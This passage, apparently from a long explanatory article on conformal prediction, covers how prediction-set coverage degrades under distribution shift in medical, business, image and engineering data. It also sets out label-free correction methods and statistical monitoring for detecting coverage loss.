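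The outcome may also differ between the two datasets. The Indian data included a diagnosis, but for Boston, Eniolade counted patients as having chronic kidney disease if their estimated filtration rate, calculated from a blood test, was below 60 during their first admission. A temporary illness can also lower that rate. Eniolade's evaluation, described as a stress test rather than a formal validation, combines label shift, missing inputs and possibly conditional shift, and nobody can separate their effects using the published figures.

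The models performed far worse in Boston than at their original site. There, they had ranked every patient with the disease above every patient without it. In Boston, they ranked a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it in 48% to 58% of cases, when guessing would give 50%.

Coverage of 21% to 25% is worse than guessing, since choosing between the two labels at random would cover about half the patients. The logistic regression model's coverage may be this low because it labelled every Boston patient as ill. It returned exactly one label for each patient and covered 23.7% of them, which is also the share who had the disease.

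*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) splits coverage by outcome for predictions of death, and the same split helps here. A model that labels everyone as ill covers all the ill patients and none of the healthy ones, so its overall coverage equals the disease rate, which was 62.5% in the Indian data and 23.7% in Boston.

With 97 patients, chance could move a figure of 24% by eight or nine points in either direction, far too little to explain the gap from 90%. At the home hospital, one model covered only 80%, which Eniolade attributes to its poorly calibrated probabilities, but the coverage guarantee does not require good probabilities. With so few patients for calibration and testing, the standard deviation of measured coverage is about five points, so the 80% may be partly due to chance.

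*Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) tested models that predict death from sepsis using the activity of patients' genes. Each of four cohorts served in turn as the new population, with nominal coverage of 90%. A model that used combined scores for groups of related genes averaged 91.0% coverage, with an average deviation of 2.6 points from 90%. Models that used individual genes, alone or with the group scores, had substantially lower coverage, although they were competitive at separating survivors from non-survivors. Good ranking of patients in a new cohort therefore doesn't guarantee good coverage. When the calibration cases came from the new cohort, coverage was close to 90% for all input types, which suggests that differences between cohorts were the main cause of the loss.

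### Eight tasks in one pandemic

Lee's study is useful because the same event affected every task. The tasks were to fill in details missing from a company's order records, such as the payment terms or the shipping point. Lee trained on orders from before February 2020, calibrated on orders from February to July 2020, and tested on later ones. Lee built all the prediction sets with APS at a nominal coverage of 90%. The table gives averages over 50 random seeds for each task. Its last column is the most important feature's share of the model's total feature importance.

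| What the model predicts | Possible labels | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Share of top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 51% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 49% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 29% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 24% |
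| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 24% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 43% |

Coverage losses range from 0.1 to 77.1 points. When Lee ran the same procedure on 2018 and 2019 data, no task lost more than 2 points, so a few months' difference does not normally cause large losses.

Coverage on the sales-group task was already below 90% before the test period. Lee calibrated on the first half of the February–July records and measured coverage on the second half, while the pandemic was already changing the orders. This is a more likely reason for the shortfall than Lee's explanation, the large number of labels, because the marginal guarantee holds for any number of labels. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, given nearly 36,000 calibration cases.

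Coverage also varied widely between models trained on the same data, which the averages obscure. For the shipping point, average coverage was 72.7% but the median was 89.9%, so at least half the models had roughly the promised coverage while others fell far below it. For the sales group, the median was 0.5%. Two companies with identical records and methods could lose very different amounts of coverage because their training runs started from different random seeds.

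The three standard tests for distribution shift that Lee tried were little help in picking out the bad cases. All three found a shift in all eight tasks, and one of them, a classifier trained to tell old orders from new ones, was right more than 99.9% of the time. But the strength of the detected shift had almost no relation to the loss of coverage, with a rank correlation of at most 0.19. (A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put the tasks in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.) A difference can be obvious without changing the scores of the true answers, as with the printed logo on the X-ray films.

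Lee proposes examining the model instead. A method called SHAP divides each prediction into contributions from the individual features. Let φⱼ be the average size of feature j's contribution, with feature 1 the most important. Lee's measure is

C = φ₁ / (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ),

where p is the number of features. The idea is that a model that leans on one feature will fail if that feature takes unfamiliar values. Computing C requires no cases from the new population. For two of the three worst tasks, the main feature was the sales document number, and almost none of the numbers in the test period had occurred in training. But new documents presumably had new numbers in 2019 too, and coverage held then, so the numbers alone don't explain the failure.

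Across the eight tasks, the rank correlation between C and the loss was 0.83. Lee suggests treating a model as vulnerable if C is above 40%, a cut-off based on a gap in these same eight values. This cut-off flags all four tasks that lost more than 15 points and the sales office, which lost almost nothing.

Adding eight datasets from other fields gave a correlation of 0.85 across all 16. This overstates the support for the rule, because four of the eight had no real shift and would have kept their coverage whatever the value of C. Of the other four, a forest-cover dataset had a C of 50% and lost 82 points of coverage, as the rule predicts, and two with low C kept their coverage. The fourth, on network attacks, lost an average of 16 points despite a C of only 21%, which the rule did not predict.

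How well the measure works also depends on the type of model. Lee's main results are for LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The correlation across the eight tasks was 0.67 and 0.55 for two programs similar to LightGBM, 0.43 for neural networks and 0.30 for random forests. A high value of C is at most a reason to examine a LightGBM model more closely before using it, and a low value doesn't show that the model is safe.

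### When adaptive scores help

In older work on images, APS seemed to partly protect coverage against shift. Kasa and Taylor calibrated six networks on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and tested them on several variants of ImageNet. Even on ImageNet-V2, whose makers gathered new photographs by closely following the original procedure, coverage fell from 90% to 77–84% with the simple score and RAPS, and to 86–90% with APS.

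On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and similar images, coverage was 50% to 58% with the simple score, 49% to 68% with RAPS and 71% to 85% with APS. APS kept more coverage by returning larger sets. For the most accurate network, APS sets averaged 27 labels on these images, compared with 4.6 on ordinary photographs. The simple score's sets averaged slightly less than one label, compared with 1.2 on ordinary photographs, so some of them were empty.

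Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of test in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, using newer networks trained on very large image collections. With APS, coverage on four ImageNet variants stayed at or near the nominal level, while with RAPS and the simple score it often fell below that level. APS again produced much larger prediction sets. Fillioux and colleagues concluded that APS is strongly robust to large shifts.

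This conclusion does not hold for every model and task. Lee's prediction sets also used APS, and they lost up to 77 points of coverage. APS helps only if the model becomes less confident where it becomes less accurate. In Lee's three worst tasks, the models became more confident on the new orders, while in the milder cases confidence mostly fell. Kasa and Taylor's results also vary with the network. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older network, ResNet-50, gets them wrong, APS coverage was 20% for ResNet-50 and between 40% and 83% for the other five networks.

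The ranking of RAPS also varies by task. On the images it did worse than APS, but on Lee's sales-group task it cut the coverage loss from 73.5 points to 10.4, probably because of its penalty. Lee added 0.01 to a label's score for every rank below the fifth, and the average set held 232 of the 459 labels. At rank 232 the penalty is about 2.3, while the model's probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The penalty therefore determines most of the set's length, and a confidently wrong model still returns a couple of hundred labels. That restores most of the coverage, but such a long list is probably of little use to a clerk. On the shipping-conditions task, which has 45 labels, RAPS lost slightly more coverage than APS.

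### What predicts a large loss?

In the engineering tests, the type of shift mattered more than the method. Across the 11 methods that always answer, coverage averaged 46% on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 81% on the two with a change of regime. Two datasets are too few to show that regime changes are usually mild. Regime changes are also harder to notice than extrapolation, because the new inputs mostly lie within the old range. An engineer can often see in advance that a model will have to extrapolate, for instance when the forecast temperature is higher than any in the records.

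The best single indicator of lost coverage was the growth in the model's error. Lawal and colleagues compared the two for each method on each dataset, 77 pairs in all, and found a rank correlation of 0.74. The pairs come from only seven datasets, so they are weaker evidence than 77 independent pairs would be. But in the steel results, too, coverage fell at each step as a gradient-boosting model's root-mean-square error rose from 114 megapascals in the random test to 175 for new grades, 218 for new families and 277 for new sources.

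In an example from building design, models were trained to predict the heating needs of buildings with glazing of up to 25% and then tested on buildings with 40%. A model made of decision trees gives the same prediction for every value beyond its last split, so two of the tree-based methods predicted an average of 22.8 kWh per square metre at both levels, when the true average at 40% was 25.4. The intervals did not shift either, and coverage was between 2% and 4% for all the tree-based methods. Conformal calibration made little difference because it had widened the intervals by an amount that suited buildings like those in the training data.

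Coverage depends on the size of the errors relative to the width of the interval. The three methods with the smallest errors under hard shift covered only 40% to 55% of cases, because their intervals had not widened enough. Even together, average width and root-mean-square error do not determine coverage exactly. For new steel sources, the average interval extended 206 megapascals either side of its centre. If the errors were normally distributed around zero with a root-mean-square size of 277 megapascals, coverage would be about 54%, but the measured coverage was 37.6%. For new families, the same calculation gives about 62%, compared with a measured 76.1%.

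Growth in error can serve as a warning only when labelled cases from the new population are available, and performance on the old population is a poor substitute. Lawal and colleagues tuned each model on familiar data, as an engineer would have to do before deployment. The improvements carried over to soft shift but had almost no relation to results under hard shift (rank correlation 0.04). For the conformal method built on Gaussian processes, tuning raised coverage from 25% to 72% on the building data but lowered it from 100% to 54% on data from a ship's turbine.

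## Can the promise be restored without labels from the new population?

The district hospital may have thousands of films before it has a hundred confirmed diagnoses. Several methods are meant to correct the threshold using only the films. Each depends on an assumption about how the two populations differ, because the same films could have very different diagnoses.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

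Suppose four districts send the same films, each showing one of four diseases, A to D. Every film diagnosed as A in the first district is B in the second, and likewise B becomes C, C becomes D and D becomes A. The third district's diagnoses are shifted by two letters from the first's, and the fourth's by three. A method that uses only the city's labelled cases and the district's films has the same information in all four districts, so it returns the same prediction sets.

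For any given film, each disease is the correct diagnosis in exactly one of the four districts. A set with two diseases therefore covers that film in two districts, and coverage averaged over the districts equals the average set size divided by 4. To cover 90% of patients in every district, the sets must contain at least 3.6 diseases on average. With K labels, the minimum is 0.9K, which makes the sets too large to be useful.

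For the same reason, we can't detect from the films alone whether the promise still holds. An alarm computed from them goes off in all four districts or in none, even if the old threshold still works in one of them.

Hospitals don't permute diagnoses in practice, so it is reasonable to assume that most such cases don't occur. The methods below differ in which cases they rule out.

### Covariate shift: weighting the old cases

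Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, assume covariate shift, where only the frequency of the inputs changes. Define the weight of an input x as

w(x) = frequency of x in the target / frequency of x in the source.

The original proof gave the new patient's score a chance of 1/100 of holding each rank among 100 scores. To see what changes, shuffle the 99 calibration cases together with the new one and ask which is new. The probability that case i is the new one, and the others come from the source, is the product of all 100 source probabilities times w(xᵢ). The relation between film and diagnosis cancels out because it is the same in both hospitals. So case i is the new one with probability

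w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x₁₀₀)).

This replaces 1/100, and the rest of the proof is again sorting and adding. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the weight of every calibration case and of the new case.
2. Divide each weight by the total, which includes the new case's own weight.
3. Sort the calibration scores and add up their shares, starting from the lowest score, until the sum reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold.
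4. If all the calibration shares together fall short of 1 − α, set the threshold to infinity and return every label.

If the weights are exact and finite, coverage in the target population is at least the nominal level. These weights depend on the inputs, unlike the fixed weights of Barber and colleagues, so each patient gets her own threshold.

Step 4 applies more often than one might expect. Suppose 99 calibration cases each have weight 1 and the new case has weight 12. The new case then holds 12/111, or 10.8%, of the total weight, and the calibration cases hold 89.2%. That is below the nominal level of 90%, so the method has to return every label. A weight of 11 would be just low enough to allow a finite threshold. More labelled cases from the old population can help, because with 999 calibration cases of weight 1, the same new case would hold only 1.2% of the total.

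Unequal weights also make the calibration set less informative. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which equals n if all n weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single case dominates. In the earlier example, group A fell from 80% of patients to 30% and group B rose from 20% to 70%. If the inputs show which group a patient belongs to, the weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for A and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for B. A calibration set of 80 A's and 20 B's then has an effective size of 10,000/256, or about 39. Weighting corrects the drop to 77.5% coverage, but one hospital's coverage now varies by about five points around its average instead of three.

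Nobody knows the exact weights for X-ray films, so a classifier estimates them. It is trained on equal numbers of old and new films to estimate the probability c that a film is new. The film's weight is c/(1 − c), so a film with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 4.

Weighting becomes a problem when the classifier separates the two populations too well. If two hospitals printed different logos on their films, the classifier could use the logos to tell the films apart perfectly, and every new film would get an enormous weight. The method would then return every diagnosis for every patient, even though the old threshold had lost no coverage. In Lee's order records, a classifier could tell old orders from new ones almost perfectly, so weighting would probably have produced useless sets even for the sales-office task, where coverage had barely changed. A deployer can leave the logo out of the weighting,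 but needs to know that it doesn't affect the scores.

### How weighting performed on engineering data

Lawal and colleagues tested weighted conformalised quantile regression at a nominal level of 95%, with weights from a classifier of this kind. An infinite interval counts as an abstention. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Soft shift: effective sample size | Abstained | Coverage when it answered | Hard shift: effective sample size | Abstained | Coverage when it answered |
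|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Building energy | 12 | 54% | 94% | 47 | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 97% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 90% | 10 | 100% | – |
| Ship's turbine | 130 | 0% | 94% | 86 | 100% | – |
| Jet engines | 203 | 1% | 96% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 97% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Soft shift is close to the situation the theory describes, and weighting helped there. On the six datasets other than the jet engines, the unweighted method covered 91% of cases on average and 83% in the worst subgroup. Among the cases it answered, the weighted method covered 95% on average and 92% in the worst subgroup. It often abstained on the three small datasets, which is unsurprising because a finite interval at this nominal level requires at least 19 calibration cases, even when they are weighted equally.

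Lawal and colleagues created the soft shift on those six datasets with a known formula, so they could also run the method with exact weights. It abstained on 28% of cases with exact weights and 26% with estimated weights, and coverage on the rest was about the same. Bad weight estimates were therefore not the main cause of the abstentions, and a better classifier would not have reduced them.

Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% across the five datasets that required extrapolation. Exact weights can't help with extrapolation, because an input that never occurs in the source has an infinite weight. Abstaining is the right response in those cases, but an engineer who needs to know the strength of old concrete still gets no answer.

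The effective sample size alone does not show whether the method will abstain. For the ship's turbine under hard shift it was 86, more than twice the figure for concrete under soft shift, yet the method abstained on every turbine case. The formula uses only the weights of the calibration cases, but abstention also depends on the weight of the new case, so a deployer should check that weight too.

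A guarantee can hold even if the finite intervals often miss, because an infinite interval always counts as a success. If a method abstains on 85% of cases by giving infinite intervals and covers 67% of the others, its total coverage is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.67, or 95%. On the concrete data, coverage was 67% on the few cases that received a finite interval. That figure comes from only about eight cases per run, but it shows that a finite interval from this method isn't necessarily safe.

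For the jet engines and the air-quality sensor, the hard shift changed the relation between inputs and answers, and weighting the inputs cannot correct that. At most 1.6% of the sensor's winter hours fell outside the earlier range on any single input. On these two datasets, the weighted method still covered 95% to 97% of the cases it answered, but this coverage was not guaranteed.

### Label shift: weighting by diagnosis

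Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Classification Under Label Shift*, assume label shift instead, where only the frequency of each disease changes. The weight of a case then depends on its label:

w(y) = frequency of y in the target / frequency of y in the source.

The shuffling argument works as before, because the ratio between the two hospitals' probabilities for a film and its diagnosis is now w(y). The new patient's diagnosis is unknown, so the method tests each possible diagnosis. To test "pneumonia", it gives the new patient the pneumonia weight, computes the weighted threshold, and includes pneumonia in the prediction set if its score is no higher than that threshold.

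The hospital can estimate the new disease frequencies from the program's predictions. Suppose that in the city the program flags 80% of pneumonia films and 10% of the others. If π is the share of pneumonia films in the district, the program should flag 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) of the films there. If it flags 31%, then π is 30%. Pneumonia accounted for 10% of the city's films, so its weight is 0.3/0.1, or 3, and the weight of all other diagnoses is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

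Suppose the old sets covered 60% of pneumonia patients and 93.3% of the others. Coverage was 90% in the city but would be 83.3% in the district. The new weights raise the threshold until average coverage is back at 90%, which enlarges the sets for all patients. How much the sets grow depends on how many wrong diagnoses score just above the old threshold.

The estimate fails if the films themselves change. If pneumonia remained at 10% but a different scanner made the program flag 20% of healthy patients, it would flag 26% of all films. The calculation would then put pneumonia at 23%, and the hospital would correct for an increase that hadn't happened. The estimate is also unstable if the program flags pneumonia films only slightly more often than other films, because a small error in the flagged share then causes a large error in π.

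A hospital with enough labelled city films of every disease can calibrate a separate threshold for each disease instead of estimating disease frequencies, because per-label coverage holds under any label shift.

### A new mix of known groups

If the population consists of groups that have not changed internally, it is enough to know the new proportions. Wang and colleagues estimate these with a classifier that gives the probability that a case belongs to each group. Let λₖ be the estimated share of group k in the new population, nₖ its number of calibration cases, and mₖ(q) the number of those that score at or below q. The threshold is the smallest q for which

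Σ λₖ mₖ(q) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

One version computes a separate threshold for each new case from that case's own group probabilities. Another averages the probabilities over a batch of new cases and uses one threshold for all of them. In the example with groups A and B, the second version would raise the threshold until average coverage reached 90%. With 30% of patients in A and 70% in B, that could mean 98% coverage for A but only 86.6% for B.

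Wang and colleagues prove that both versions reach nominal coverage if the classifier is accurate enough. For the batch version, the classifier's average probabilities only have to match the true group shares in every possible mix. This is a weaker condition than being right about each case, but it can still fail. If the film doesn't show whether a patient is in intensive care, a classifier trained in the city would return the city's 10% for every film, even in a district where the true share is 40%, so the threshold would not change.

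The experiments used 26 broad categories of ImageNet photographs as the groups, which are easy to tell apart, and simulated 100 mixes of them at a nominal level of 90%. With an ordinary threshold and the simple score 1 − p, coverage averaged 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points between mixes. The case-by-case version averaged 91.0% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and the batch version averaged 91.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The batch version did as well as a method given the true proportions.

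The improvement is therefore in consistency. Average coverage was never low, but a user with an unlucky mix could have had coverage several points below the promised level. Wang and colleagues report no set sizes, so it is unknown how much larger, if at all, the sets had to be to achieve this consistency.

Wang and colleagues also propose a version for calibration data without group labels. It keeps only the calibration cases that most resemble the new case, according to a neural network's internal representation, and gives the closest ones the most weight. Coverage held in most of the simulated mixes but varied more than with known groups. The result depends on a setting that controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. They chose this setting separately for each model, score and nominal level. A deployer without new labels could do that only by simulating shifts on old data.

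### Preparing for the worst case

A deployer who can't say how the population will change may still be willing to assume a limit on how much it will change. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2024) consider every target population within a given distance of the source and choose a threshold that keeps the promised coverage in the worst of them. In practice, this means calibrating to a higher coverage level than the one promised.

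The choice of distance matters a great deal. With total variation, a target at distance d can lose d in coverage, so a promise of 90% requires calibration at 90% + d. If d exceeds 10 points, the sets must contain every label. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the target's and the source's probabilities, is more forgiving because it heavily penalises targets in which rare scores become common. If the calibration level is β and the divergence is at most ρ, the worst possible coverage z below β solves

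z ln(z/β) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − β)) = ρ.

To guarantee coverage z of 90% after the shift, the calibration level β has to be 95% if the divergence ρ is about 0.02, and 99% if ρ is about 0.14. In the earlier example, where normally distributed scores rose by 0.5, the divergence is 0.125. Calibrating at 98.8% would raise the threshold from 1.28 to 2.24. Coverage after the shift would then be about 96%, although a threshold of 1.78 would have been enough for 90%. The sets would be larger than necessary because the threshold also allows for worse shifts than the one that occurred.

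If the deployer instead knows that no true answer's score rises by more than a fixed amount, adding that amount to the threshold restores the promise. In the same example, adding 0.5 gives exactly 90% coverage, though a hospital would struggle to justify such a limit.

When the groups are known, the worst case is a population made up entirely of the hardest group. Wang and colleagues included a threshold calibrated for this case in their comparison. Its coverage met the nominal level in every simulated mix, but far exceeded it. The excess coverage may be acceptable when a miss would have very serious consequences, since the method needs no estimate of the new mix.

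The deployer can't use the new inputs to decide what limit to set. Differences between earlier sites are a better guide, though the steel simulation above shows how much losses can vary between new groups.

### Using the model's own uncertainty

Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, give up the guarantee and enlarge the sets when the model seems unsure. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is −Σ p ln p over the model's label probabilities. It is 0 if one label has all the probability and highest if all labels are equally likely. The method has three steps:

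1. Compute the entropy of the model's prediction for each new case.
2. Take the 90th percentile of these entropies, u, if the nominal level is 90%.
3. Multiply every label's probability by u, or by u² in a stronger version, and apply the old threshold. If u is below 1, leave the probabilities alone.

For the patient with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08, the old rule included only labels with a probability of at least 0.15. If u is 1.3, the threshold falls to 0.15/1.3, or about 0.115, so the third disease enters the set.

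A second method first adjusts the model slightly after each batch of new images to lower the entropy of its predictions, then applies the same scaling. The table gives the coverage of the versions that use u² at a nominal level of 90%, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

| New images | Old threshold | Entropy scaling | Scaling with updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 81% (2.5) | 91% (7.6) | 91% (8.7) |
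| ImageNet-R (drawings and similar images) | 50% (3.4) | 72% (23.3) | 80% (16.1) |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be hard) | 3% (3.4) | 27% (15.1) | 30% (10.1) |
| Animals in camera traps | 84% (3.9) | 88% (5.5) | 89% (5.6) |
| Microscope images of cells | 84% (82) | 90% (137) | 93% (177) |
| Satellite images | 87% (6.2) | 96% (15.3) | 94% (16.4) |

Entropy scaling recovered most of the missing coverage when the loss was modest, usually by making the sets much larger. On the drawings, it did little better than an uncalibrated method that adds labels until the model's probabilities total 90%. That method achieved 69% coverage with an average of 20.9 labels per set. Updating the model helped most on corrupted photographs. With the heaviest random noise, coverage was 7% with the old threshold, 38% with scaling alone and 84% with scaling and updating together.

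The size of the correction depends on the entropy in the new population, not on how much it differs from the entropy in the old one. That may explain why satellite images, which had lost only three points, ended up six points above the target. A deployer without labels also can't tell which power of u to use. When Kasa and colleagues used the true labels to work out the ideal correction, mild and moderate shifts needed a power between 1 and 2, while harder shifts needed a higher one.

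With only two labels, entropy can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, so u never reaches 1 and scaling changes nothing. This form of the method would not have helped the kidney-disease models. Like APS, it also relies on the model becoming less confident where it becomes less accurate. In Lee's three worst tasks the models became more confident, so the correction would probably have shrunk as coverage collapsed.

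### Guessing the missing labels

Another approach is to let the model label the new cases and calibrate on those pseudo-labels. Using them directly sets the threshold too low, as explained earlier, so Siahkali and colleagues replace the least certain ones with random labels. A random label never scores lower than the model's top prediction, so this can raise the threshold but never lower it.

The method chooses the cut-off for "least certain" using the old population. For each possible cut-off, it pseudo-labels the old cases, computes the threshold, and checks that threshold's coverage on old cases with known answers. It keeps the highest cut-off that reaches nominal coverage, since this randomises the fewest labels, and applies it to the new cases. If the model is uncertain about more of the new cases, more of them get random labels and the threshold rises.

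The theory again assumes unchanged answer frequencies and a limited movement of the inputs, but even so it doesn't promise nominal coverage. The randomised version is guaranteed to cover at least as much as the plain one, whose lower bound is

1 − α − (the model's loss in the target population).

The loss is 1 when the model's top prediction is wrong and between 0 and 1 when that prediction is correct but has only a narrow lead. If the model is wrong on 30% of new cases, a nominal level of 80% gives a coverage bound of at most 50%.

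Siahkali and colleagues tested the method at a nominal level of 80% on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs in 10 or 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), after changing the images' appearance and adding noise. They also tested entropy scaling. The last column shows what calibration on true labels from the new population would give. The average number of labels is again in brackets.

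| Images and noise level | Old threshold | Entropy scaling | Partly random pseudo-labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.6 | 37% (0.5) | 80% (3.2) | 76% (2.7) | 80% (3.2) |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 24% (0.4) | 62% (3.1) | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 52% (0.9) | 61% (1.2) | 91% (3.8) | 80% (2.3) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30% (0.8) | 39% (1.2) | 78% (4.8) | 80% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75% (4.5) | 95% (17.3) | 93% (15.2) | 80% (5.8) |
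| CIFAR-100, 0.7 | 56% (5.0) | 84% (20.5) | 86% (24.6) | 80% (17.1) |

Both methods covered more than the old threshold in every row, but neither was reliably close to 80%. On CIFAR-100 with mild noise, the old threshold was only five points short. Little more than one extra label per set would have been enough, but both corrections more than tripled the size of the sets. On the noisiest digits, coverage remained far too low with both methods. Without labels, a user could not tell whether the corrected sets were three times too large or still missed almost half the answers.

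### Reweighting with optimal transport

Correia and Louizos use their label-free version of the Wasserstein bound to choose weights for the calibration cases. The method computes the score of every possible label for each new case and builds two reference distributions, one meant to lie below the true answers' scores and one above them. It then adjusts the weights step by step to make this bound on the average coverage gap as small as possible:

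½ × p_max × [W(calibration, low) + W(calibration, high) + mean(high) − mean(low)].

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, "calibration" means the reweighted calibration scores, and p_max is the highest value of their density. The threshold is the weighted quantile of those scores. The method doesn't have to assume covariate shift or label shift, but it assumes that the true scores lie between the two references. Of the two ranges described earlier, only the very wide one, from each case's lowest score to its highest, ensures this.

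The formula shows how little the new inputs can contribute. Once the curve of the reweighted scores lies between the two reference curves, moving it closer to one takes it equally far from the other, so the sum of the two distances stays the same and only p_max can still change. Minimising the bound can therefore pull the calibration scores into the range between the references, but within that range it only favours flatter distributions, which need not be closer to the true one. If the true scores lie near the top of the range and the reweighted ones near the bottom, the sets will still cover too little.

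## How can a deployer find out that coverage has fallen, and repair it with new labels?

A deployer needs labels from the new population to check whether a label-free correction has worked. If experts at the district hospital establish the true diagnosis for some of its patients, the hospital can count how often the prediction sets contained it. With enough of these diagnoses, the hospital can also calculate its own threshold to replace the city's.

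### Auditing a random sample

Suppose the hospital draws 100 of last month's patients at random and finds that the sets contained the true diagnosis for 82 of them. If true coverage were 90%, each patient would have a one in ten chance of a miss, so

P(18 or more misses) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.010,

where the sum runs over k from 18 to 100. Chance alone would produce an audit this bad about once in a hundred times. The exact 95% interval for true coverage, which comes from the same formula, runs from 73% to 89%. The hospital therefore has good evidence that its coverage is below 90%, but the loss could be one point or 17.

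The audit does not prove that the population has changed, because coverage also varies from one calibration to the next. If the city calibrated on only 99 patients, 18 or more misses in 100 would occur about 5% of the time without any shift. But the patients are no better off in that case, and the remedy is the same.

Small audits often fail to detect moderate drops in coverage. Suppose the hospital acts whenever it finds 16 or more misses in 100 patients. It will act in 4% of audits when coverage is still 90%, in 43% when coverage has fallen to 85%, and in 87% when it has fallen to 80%. Halving the width of the confidence interval for coverage takes about four times as many labels. If only ten of the 100 patients come from intensive care, the audit provides very little information about coverage there.

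### Paying for repeated looks

A hospital that audits every month and tolerates a 5% risk of a false alarm each time has a 46% risk of at least one false alarm in a year. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the audits. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, consider giving audit number i a share of 6/(π²i²), since these shares add up to 1 over an unlimited number of audits. The first audit then gets 3% and the tenth 0.03%, so later audits need much stronger evidence to raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that this method loses much of its statistical power because it ignores the fact that successive audits share most of their data.

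A better way is to treat monitoring as betting. The hospital starts with a stake of 1. After each newly labelled case, it doubles the stake if the prediction set missed the true answer and multiplies it by 8/9 if it didn't. At a miss rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The hospital can therefore check the stake after every case and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% risk of ever raising a false one.

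If the miss rate is 20%, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 70 labelled cases. If it is 15%, even the best multipliers need about 250. Checking continuously makes a fall in coverage harder to detect than it is with a single planned audit. With the 18 misses and 82 hits from the audit above, the stake ends at 2¹⁸ × (8/9)⁸², or about 17, just short of the 20 needed for an alarm at the 5% level. The single planned audit gave a probability of 1% for the same results.

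*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies betting to the miss rate of prediction sets. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow for uncertainty about the old miss rate and for increases too small to matter. They compute an upper bound on the miss rate in the source population and a lower bound on the miss rate in the target that holds at all times at once. An alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. In a test on small photographs, with nominal coverage of 90% and a tolerance of five percentage points, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently set off the alarm.

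When the population keeps drifting, the method tracks average coverage since monitoring began, which can hide a recent loss. Suppose the miss rate is 10% for the first 1,000 cases and then jumps to 20%. The average miss rate takes another 1,000 cases to reach 15%, so if the monitor allows a rise of up to five points above 10%, any alarm before then would be false.

Simple betting has a similar weakness, because the stake shrinks while nothing is wrong. After 1,000 ordinary cases, the doubling bet above would typically need about 900 more cases to detect a miss rate of 20%, instead of 70. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, avoid most of this added delay by dividing the initial stake among many bettors who start at different times. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift, and they prove that no method with the same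 control of false alarms can do fundamentally better. In the example, the delay would fall from 900 cases to roughly 300.

### Alarms about any change, and alarms about coverage

Conformal test martingales are an older form of betting that uses the rank of each new score, not only whether the set missed. If the cases are exchangeable, the share p of scores at least as high as the new one is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A bettor who expects unusually high scores can multiply the stake by 1.5 − p, which is 1.48 when p is 0.02. A stake that grows large is evidence against exchangeability.

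Ranks contain more information than a count of misses, so these monitors can be fast. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) changed the relation between inputs and answers in three datasets and limited the probability of a false alarm to 1%. The martingale raised the alarm after an average of 115, 192 and 170 cases, compared with 475, 608 and 813 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which tracks misses. The gap was much smaller for monitors that only limit how often false alarms occur, here to about one in 20,000 cases. On the first dataset, for example, the delays were 102 and 111 cases.

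A martingale alarm doesn't necessarily mean that coverage has fallen. On medical-spending data, Prinster and colleagues created a shift that raised coverage, and the ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway. Their version first reweights the calibration cases for covariate shift, and raises an alarm only if the reweighted scores still look wrong. A second martingale monitors only the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the likely cause is a covariate shift too severe for reweighting to correct. If only the first does, the relation between input and answer has probably changed.

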